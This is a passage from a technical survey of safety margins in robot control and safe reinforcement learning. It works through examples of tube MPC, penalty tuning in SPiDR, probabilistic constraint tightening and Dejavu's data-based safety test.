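The controller in *Robust Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control for Autonomous Racing on Three-Dimensional Tracks* (2026) has both kinds of margin, and both take effect mainly in the later part of each plan. The car can therefore use nearly all its grip now while the planner reserves some for a corner further ahead. The planner releases part of that reserve as it replans closer to the corner. The tube grows during aggressive manoeuvres and tends to shrink afterwards. Because its size is part of the planning problem, the optimiser can trade off a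 faster manoeuvre against the wider margin it would need.

### SPiDR's loss of reward in simulation

SPiDR's safety theorem does not bound the lost reward. As and colleagues point out that the policy may avoid high-reward places that are safe in reality, only because the simulators' predictions for them differ.

To test the effect of the penalty weight λ, researchers trained policies to balance a pole on a simulated cart, using nine values of λ from 0 to 0.95 and several sizes of mismatch in the strength of the cart's motor. With λ = 0.6, the policy met the cost limit at every mismatch tested but lost some reward, and the loss varied with the mismatch. The paper plots this loss but doesn't report it as a number. A developer who doesn't know the size of the mismatch has to choose λ for the worst plausible case, and loses reward even if the real mismatch turns out to be small.

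A value of the weight λ does not carry over from one training set-up to another. On the same balancing task, the SPiDR paper also combines its method with a different learning algorithm and with SauteRL, which limits the cost of each episode. It tests weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 1, and reports that the policies met the limit above 0.01 with a minor drop in performance. The only weight tested above 0.01 was 1, so the smallest sufficient weight could be anywhere between the two.

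For the six tasks tested in a different simulator from the one used in training, the SPiDR paper divides each policy's reward by the best reward achievable in the test simulator. It describes SPiDR's reward as competitive with the optimum on four of them: a walking humanoid, a running quadruped, a two-legged walker and the race car. The list omits the navigation task and the cart that swings up a pole. The penalty may reduce reward more on the swing-up task because the task requires hard pushes and a nearly upright pole, where the penalty is largest.

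Comparing a safe policy with an unsafe one exaggerates the reward lost to the margin. In the square-root example, suppose a policy trained without a margin has a real cost of 40 instead of the permitted 25. Its reward is 20√40 ≈ 126, while a policy trained with a margin of 5 earns 89, or 29% less. But no policy that respects the limit can earn more than 100, so the margin reduces the reward by only about 11%. The rest of the gap is reward that the robot could earn only by breaking the limit. Dividing by the best achievable reward, the method used by As and colleagues, avoids this mistake if the best policy must also meet the limit.

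The tests on the real race car used weights of 65, 60, 55 and 45, and the policy with a weight of 45 met the limit and still performed well. Since 45 was the lowest nonzero weight tested, a smaller one might also have met the limit.

### A balancing robot for which tightening was free

Tightening caused no measurable loss of performance in Fici and colleagues' simulation of a two-wheeled robot. The robot's region of attraction, the set of starting states from which a controller can bring it back to balance, had the same estimated size with ordinary MPC, tightened MPC and a simple feedback law.

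Two features of the design, besides the softened state limits, make this result less surprising. The margins start at zero and grow along the plan, so tightening never restricts the first command, the only one the robot carries out before planning again. The tightened controller could therefore use the full 2.2 V whenever the robot was about to fall. Also, all three controllers give identical commands close to balance, where no limit is active.

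The margin was also small, covering disturbances of up to 0.075 V, about 3% of the voltage limit. In the hardware runs with the simple feedback law, the researchers disturbed the robot with pulses of up to 1.4 V, almost 19 times as much. A margin for disturbances of that size could take up most of the available voltage, and the simulated comparison doesn't measure how much that would reduce task performance.

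A region of attraction is also a coarse measure of performance, because two controllers that recover from the same starting states get the same percentage even if one takes twice as long or rolls twice as far.

### When the cautious policy does better

The concavity theorem concerns reward in the system used for training. On hardware, a margin can raise the reward, because a policy that is slightly slower in simulation may lose less reward when the simulator is wrong.

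Suppose the cart has to drive 5 m at a constant speed and then stop on a line 1 m further on. Without a margin, it plans to drive at 2.00 m/s and brake at 2 m/s², which takes 3.5 seconds. If the real brakes manage only 1.8 m/s², it overshoots the line by 11 cm and has to back up, and the whole task takes 4.1 seconds. With a margin of 0.1 m, the cart drives at 1.90 m/s, so even the weak brakes can stop it on the line, and the task takes 3.7 seconds. If the brakes work as modelled, the cart brakes a little more gently and takes the same time.

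The margin therefore adds 0.2 seconds when the model is right and saves 0.4 seconds when the brakes are weak. If the brakes are weak in more than about three runs out of ten, the cart with the margin is faster on average.

SPiDR's race car gained from caution in the same way, because overshooting the goal lowers its reward. At each step, the car earns a reward equal to how much closer it has moved to the goal, plus a bonus while it is within 0.3 m of it. A car that overshoots loses the bonus and some of the reward it has already earned.

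This advantage depends on the task. SPiDR's caution brought no such gain on the Go1 quadruped, which had no goal to overshoot. A margin also stops helping once it is larger than the error it has to cover. With a 0.5 m margin, the cart would need about 5 seconds even with weak brakes, which is longer than it takes to overshoot and back up.

### Comparing results from different tasks

The same method can reduce performance by very different amounts on two tasks. Pan and colleagues' backoffs reduced the yield by 2% in one chemical process and the amount of product by 22% in the other.

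Percentage losses of reward are especially hard to compare because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. In the square-root example, a margin of 5 lowers the reward from 100 to 89.4, a loss of 10.6%. If the developer adds a bonus of 100 per completed episode that every policy collects, the same margin lowers the reward from 200 to 189.4, a loss of 5.3%, although the robot behaves as before. Physical quantities such as speed, lap time or yield do not have this problem, but a 2% loss of speed is still not directly comparable to a 2% loss of yield.

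The most informative comparisons keep the task and the robot fixed and change only the margin. The quadrotor's three laps come close to this, as do the Go1 trials, in which every policy received the same commands.

A developer can measure the trade-off for a new task with two training runs. If the best reward is 100 at a limit of 25 and 89.4 at a limit of 20, it can be at most 78.8 at a limit of 15, because the best reward is a concave function of the limit. The next 5 units of margin will therefore reduce the reward by at least another 10.6. This bound holds only if the runs come close to the best possible policies. Repeating each run with several random seeds shows how much of the difference in reward is due to chance.

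## Can a margin be made smaller without giving up safety?

A fixed margin has to cover the worst error anywhere, so it is larger than necessary for most of a run. Benders and colleagues shrank their quadrotor's tube by recalibrating it from flight logs, but gave up the proof that supported the original constants. Other methods vary the margin with what the robot is doing, allow a stated probability of violation, or use real data to justify a less cautious policy.

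### A tube that changes with speed and control effort

Lopez, Slotine and How (2019), in *Dynamic Tube MPC for Nonlinear Systems*, make the size of the tube part of the planning problem. Their feedback law keeps a combined error, the velocity error plus λ times the position error, below a bound Φ that follows

dΦ/dt = −αΦ + Δ + D + η.

Here α is the rate at which feedback removes error, Δ bounds the model error in the planned state, D bounds outside disturbances such as wind, and η is a small design constant. This is the continuous-time tube equation again, except that Δ now depends on the plan and the planner may change α along the way. If everything on the right stays constant, the position tube settles at a radius of

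(Δ + D + η)/(αλ).

The test robot's air drag is uncertain, with Δ = 0.2v² at speed v. With λ = 2 per second, D = 0.5 m/s², η = 0.1 m/s² and α at its maximum of 4 per second, the tube's radius in the direction of travel is 10 cm at 1 m/s and 23 cm at the top speed of 2.5 m/s. A fixed tube would need the 23 cm radius everywhere. A dynamic tube shrinks as the robot slows down, so the robot can slow for a narrow gap and speed up again in the open. The quadrotor planner with the 52 cm margin had to slow the whole flight instead.

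In simulation, the planner did this on a 25 m course with five obstacles. When Lopez and colleagues replaced Δ with a constant, the optimiser found no plan from the same straight-line starting guess. The problem is non-convex, so a better guess might have led to a plan.

The planner can also shrink the tube by raising α. In a separate test with known drag, α could range from 0.5 to 4 per second, which by the formula reduces the steady radius from 60 cm to 7.5 cm. Keeping α at 4 constantly would make the robot react strongly to sensor noise and use up motor capacity that the planner needs for the trajectory. The objective therefore penalises a high α, and the optimiser raised it only near obstacles. The simulated robot stayed inside its changing tube in all 1,000 runs with random disturbances. Random disturbances are a mild test, but the proof covers the worst case.

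The proof applies only if disturbances act on the robot in the same way as its motors do, and if the robot has as many motor inputs as outputs to control. It also requires a valid bound Δ at every speed, which takes more measurements than a single worst-case bound. An error in Δ at low speed would be especially dangerous, because the planner slows down to pass close to obstacles.

### A disturbance bound that depends on the state

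In *State-Dependent Dynamic Tube MPC*, Surma and Jamshidnejad (2023) let the whole disturbance set vary with the robot's state. At each step of the plan, their controller carries the previous error set forward through the feedback law and adds every disturbance that could occur anywhere in the tube's current cross-section.

Suppose the cart drifts by at most 0.01 m per step on smooth floor and 0.02 m on rough floor. A fixed tube is 0.04 m wide on both floors. The state-dependent tube is 0.02 m wide on smooth floor. When the cart reaches the rough floor, this tube grows to 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.03 m, then 0.035 m, and approaches 0.04 m. The planner must switch to the larger disturbance as soon as any part of the tube overlaps the rough floor, even if the planned position is still on smooth floor. No local disturbance set is larger than the overall one, so the state-dependent tube always fits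 inside the fixed tube.

Surma and Jamshidnejad use a fuzzy model to describe how disturbances vary. The model is a set of if-then rules with gradual transitions between them. An expert can write the first rules, such as "if the ground is rough, drift is large", and the robot can tune them as it collects data. In simulated search-and-rescue tasks, their controller found plans in more cases than a controller with a fixed tube, and its plans were less cautious.

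The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the rules. If an expert underestimates the drift on gravel, the tube is too thin there, and checking the stability proof would not reveal the mistake. Engineers could use the counting formula to check the rules against logged errors, but they would need a separate sample of 59 errors for each type of ground to get 95% coverage with 95% confidence.

### Tubes learned from parallel simulation

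For a robot with complicated dynamics, it may be impossible to derive a tube equation. *Dynamic Tube MPC* (Compton, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to predict the tube instead. The paper's robot, ARCHER, balances by hopping on one leg and turning three flywheels. It has 16 state variables, but the planner treats it as a point that moves at a commanded velocity. The tube has to cover the distance between this point and the hopping robot.

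The researchers ran 8,192 copies of the robot at once in simulation and collected 409,600 runs of 20 seconds, about 95 days of motion. The network sees the last 25 tracking errors and the planned motion, and predicts a tube radius for each of the next 25 steps of 0.1 s. Training penalises a radius that is too small nine times as heavily as one that is too large by the same amount, which yields a tube that contains the error 90% of the time. (The published formula has the two weights the wrong way round, presumably a misprint, since the trained tubes did reach 90% on simulated runs held back from training.)

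The error history matters because the same error can be growing or shrinking, and a network given only the latest error has to allow for both. In tests with histories of 1 to 50 steps, longer histories gave tighter tubes with the same coverage, though the gain levelled off after about 25 steps.

In a comparison run in simulation, a robot with a top speed of 0.2 m/s had to pass through a narrow gap to reach its goal. With a fixed tube sized for that speed, it could not get there. With a fixed tube sized for a top speed of 0.04 m/s, it took about 40 seconds, and with the learned tube about 20. All three tubes were set at the 90% level, so the time saved did not come from accepting more risk.

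Compton and colleagues then ran the planner on the real ARCHER at ten plans a second. To help the tube carry over to hardware, they had randomised the simulated robot's physical parameters, including its centre of mass (within 5 mm). They show two trials, one along a straight line through a tight gap and one through a cluttered area. In both, the robot moved fast in the open and slowed between obstacles, almost stopping in the tight gap.

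The researchers mention other successful trials but do not say how many attempts or collisions there were. Two successes would show with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 22%, but only if they had not been selected for publication. The researchers also did not run a fixed tube on the robot for comparison, so the evidence for the time saved comes from the simulated gap.

A learned tube also lacks the worst-case guarantee. At the 90% level, the error may lie outside the tube in one step out of ten, or about once a second. This is harmless in open space but can cause a collision in a gap. The researchers shaped their random training motions to resemble real plans, but they name the remaining difference between the two as the method's main limitation.

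### Accepting a stated probability of violation

An engineer who knows how the errors are distributed can choose the probability of violation and calculate the margin from it. For one limit and normally distributed errors, the rule is

margin = quantile × standard deviation of the tracking error.

Take the cart's error equation, e⁺ = 0.5e + w, and let w be a normally distributed disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.01 m, independent at each step. In the long run the variance V of the error satisfies V = 0.25V + 0.0001, so the standard deviation is √0.000133 ≈ 0.0115 m. The margins are then:

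| Probability of respecting the limit at one step | Quantile | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.015 m |
| 95% | 1.64 | 0.019 m |
| 99% | 2.33 | 0.027 m |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 0.036 m |
| 99.99% | 3.72 | 0.043 m |

No finite margin is completely safe here, since a normal distribution has no largest value. But the risk falls fairly quickly as the margin grows. At the bottom of the table, less than 1 cm of extra margin cuts the risk tenfold.

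These probabilities apply to one limit at one time step. If the cart's plan stays at the tightened limit for 100 steps with a 95% margin, the cart will break the limit in five of them on average. To keep the whole run safe with 95% probability, the engineer can divide the permitted 5% among the steps, which leaves 0.05% for each and raises the margin from 0.019 to 0.038 m. With a wall on each side, there are two limits at every step and the margin becomes 0.040 m. Requiring safety over a whole run therefore removes much of the reduction that a 95% margin seemed to offer.

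A probabilistic margin saves more space over a worst-case tube when feedback is slow. Suppose the cart's feedback removes only a tenth of the error per step. A tube for disturbances of up to 0.02 m, or two standard deviations, would be 0.02/(1 − 0.9) = 0.20 m wide, because it assumes that they all push the same way. The 99.9% margin is only 0.071 m, because independent disturbances partly cancel. This smaller margin is justified only if the disturbances are independent. A constant error of 0.01 m per step, for example, would build up to 0.10 m and exceed it.

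Kerz, Teutsch and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Tube-Based Stochastic Predictive Control*, avoid assuming a normal distribution. For each step of the plan, they look for the loosest limits on the nominal state that keep the real state within all its limits with probability p. If the distribution is unknown, they calculate the errors that recorded disturbance sequences would cause, and require the limits to hold for all but a set number of these samples. Their condition covers all the limits at one step together, but still treats each step separately.

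A probabilistic margin can leave a robot unable to replan. If the margin covers only 95% of cases, a rare, large disturbance can still push the robot to a state from which no valid plan exists. Kerz and colleagues therefore add a stricter condition on the first step of each plan, based on a hard bound on the disturbance. They also use worst-case margins for measurement noise. So even a controller that accepts occasional violations needs a worst-case bound to guarantee that it can keep planning. They tested their method in simulation.

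### Testing a new policy on data from an old one

Dejavu, a method by Tangri and Calliess, uses real data to check whether a policy trained in simulation is safe enough to deploy. The real robot must already have a baseline policy known to be safe. A developer trains a less cautious candidate in simulation and evaluates it on data from runs of the baseline policy, before the candidate controls the robot.

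The calculation relies on importance weighting. Suppose the baseline brakes gently half the time and hard half the time, while the candidate would brake gently 60% of the time. Gentle braking is then 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as common under the candidate, and hard braking 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times. If gentle braking costs 0.1 on average and hard braking 0.3, the weighted average of the recorded costs is

0.5 × 1.2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.18.

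This is exactly the candidate's expected cost, 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3. Over a longer run, Dejavu weights the cost at each step by the product of all ratios up to that step. The calculation does not use the simulator, so a bad simulator cannot make an unsafe candidate look safe.

Dejavu uses the weighted costs to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's expected cost. It approves the candidate once this bound, plus an allowance for costs after the recorded runs end, is no higher than the real limit d. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it, so they can stop collecting data as soon as the candidate passes. Each test also uses up part of a fixed error budget, which keeps the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy below a chosen level, even over an unlimited series of candidates.

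### How the margin affects the data needed

The room between the candidate's weighted cost and the limit, after the allowance, is the slack s. For a candidate that met a simulated limit of d − m, Tangri and Calliess prove

s ≥ m − γᴴc_max/(1 − γ) − gap.

H is the number of steps in each recorded run, and the middle term is the largest discounted cost that could follow after the recording ends. With γ = 0.99, c_max = 1 and runs of 1,000 steps, it is only 0.004. The gap is the margin from the simulation lemma, plus a term for any difference in the starting states.

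Suppose the real limit is 10, the developer trains against 6, and the simulator puts 0.03% of the probability on the wrong next states. The gap is then 9,900 × 0.0003 ≈ 3, and the guaranteed slack is about 1. Training against 5 would raise the slack to about 2. The developer doesn't need to know the gap to use the test. If the margin is too small, the candidate fails the test and the developer loses time and data, but the robot keeps running the baseline policy.

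A small slack takes many runs to detect. The average of n runs typically misses the true expected cost by σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the weighted cost. This error must be smaller than the slack s, so n must be larger than about (σ/s)². With σ = 4, that is 16 runs for a slack of 1 and 64 for a slack of 0.5. Reaching a confident verdict takes several times as many runs, but halving the slack still quadruples the number needed.

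Tangri and Calliess's bounds also contain a term that grows only in proportion to 1/s, where s is the slack, because a few rare runs could have very high weighted costs. This term dominates when the slack is large. Their simulated running task has a cost limit of 5. With their settings, the lower bound for a first test with a slack of 1 is more than 2,000 runs on average, but they allowed 1,024 runs per test. A candidate would therefore need a slack of about 2 to have a good chance of passing, which would leave 40% of the limit unused. This unused part is also a margin, but it covers statistical uncertainty, and more data can shrink it.

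### Dejavu's three benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks with 20 training runs each. In the first, a simulated runner incurs a cost whenever it exceeds 3.21 m/s. In the second, a robot must reach a goal without entering hazard regions, and in the third, an agent crosses a frozen lake while avoiding icy tiles. They did not test on hardware but used a second simulator with different settings in place of the real system, and they deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic.

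Dejavu kept unsafe deployments within its 10% budget on all three tasks and collected more reward than SPiDR, which also stayed safe. A method that learned directly on the target system collected the most reward but often broke the limit. An older test-based method was safe but barely improved on its starting policy. With 20 runs per task, even a perfect record would show only that at least 86% of deployments are safe, at 95% confidence, so the 90% guarantee depends more on the proof than on these results.

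SPiDR's penalty weight had to be tuned for each target system, which involved deploying policies that might be unsafe. The researchers tried four or five weights per task, each on three versions of the target, and settled on 0.1 for the first two tasks and 5 for the lake. SPiDR's official count of target data is zero, but that leaves out these trials. Dejavu used the same settings for its penalty and weight cap on every task, but it needed far more target data in its tests, an average of 9.6 million steps for the runner. At 50 commands a second, that would take a real robot 53 hours.

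The candidates trained with no margin, since the simulated limit equalled the real one. The inequality therefore guaranteed them no slack, and any candidate that used its full simulated limit would have been unsafe in the less favourable target system. The starting policies, however, had large margins. The runner's starting policy trained against a limit of 0.5 instead of 5, and the navigation task's against 1 instead of 8. Candidates had to stay close to the current baseline, so Dejavu began with a heavily tightened policy and relaxed it in steps.

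Candidates have to stay close because the weights can grow very large. After 20 gentle brakings in a row, the weight in the earlier example is 1.2²⁰ ≈ 38, and a few such runs would dominate the average. Dejavu therefore caps the weight at about 2.7. The cap removes some of the recorded cost, which can make a candidate look safer than it is, and the proof assumes the cap never takes effect.

In the experiments, the cap lowered the average weight, which would otherwise be 1, to 0.80 for the runner, 0.92 for the navigation task and 0.98 for the lake. If the runner's reduction were the same at every step, then under the worst-case formula, the test could underestimate the cost by 20, four times the limit. The real error is probably far smaller, because the formula assumes the maximum cost at every step, and most of the capping happens late in a run, when costs are heavily discounted. Strictly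 speaking, the guarantee still does not cover these experiments.

Dejavu also assumes that the robot's dynamics stay the same and that each run starts afresh. These assumptions fail if the robot's joints wear or if it works continuously without resets.

### A margin that shrinks as the robot collects data

A policy can also adapt to the real robot while it runs. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, train a policy across many randomised simulators together with an encoder, a neural network that summarises recent experience as a short list of numbers. This list tells the policy what kind of system it is controlling. After N real measurements, their bound on the expected cost is

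C(π) ≤ d + Lε(N),

where ε(N) is the expected error of the encoder's estimate and L limits how fast the cost changes with that error. As the estimate improves, the possible excess over the limit shrinks towards zero.

Until then, a margin has to cover it. Han and Feng make the policy more cautious by judging each action on its worst outcomes, for example the costliest half, instead of its average cost. If this lowers the expected cost by at least Lε(N), the policy meets the original limit. The robot starts out cautious and becomes less so as data come in. If Lε(N) falls from 3 to 1, for instance, the caution only has to lower the expected cost by 1.

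The estimate is an abstract code learned by the network, not a set of physical parameters such as mass or friction, so an engineer can't check it with a scale or a friction test. The theory also gives no rate at which ε(N) shrinks. It guarantees a safe level of caution only after some unspecified number of measurements, so the guarantee doesn't cover the robot's first moments in operation. Han and Feng fill both gaps by estimating ε, L and the effect of caution in simulation. The bound also assumes that the real robot resembles the training simulators.

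They compared their method with SPiDR on 64 simulated test systems per task, with physical parameters that could fall outside the training range. In a navigation task with a cost limit of 10, their policy had an average cost of 8.9 and a reward of 49.6, while SPiDR had a cost of 11.2 and a reward of 43.4. Without the extra caution, their policy's cost was 10.1 and its reward 54.2. The encoder alone therefore brought the cost close to the limit, and the remaining margin brought it below the limit but lowered the reward by about 9%. In a driving task with a limit of 20, both methods stayed within the limit, with a cost of 16.8 for their policy and 18.5 for SPiDR.
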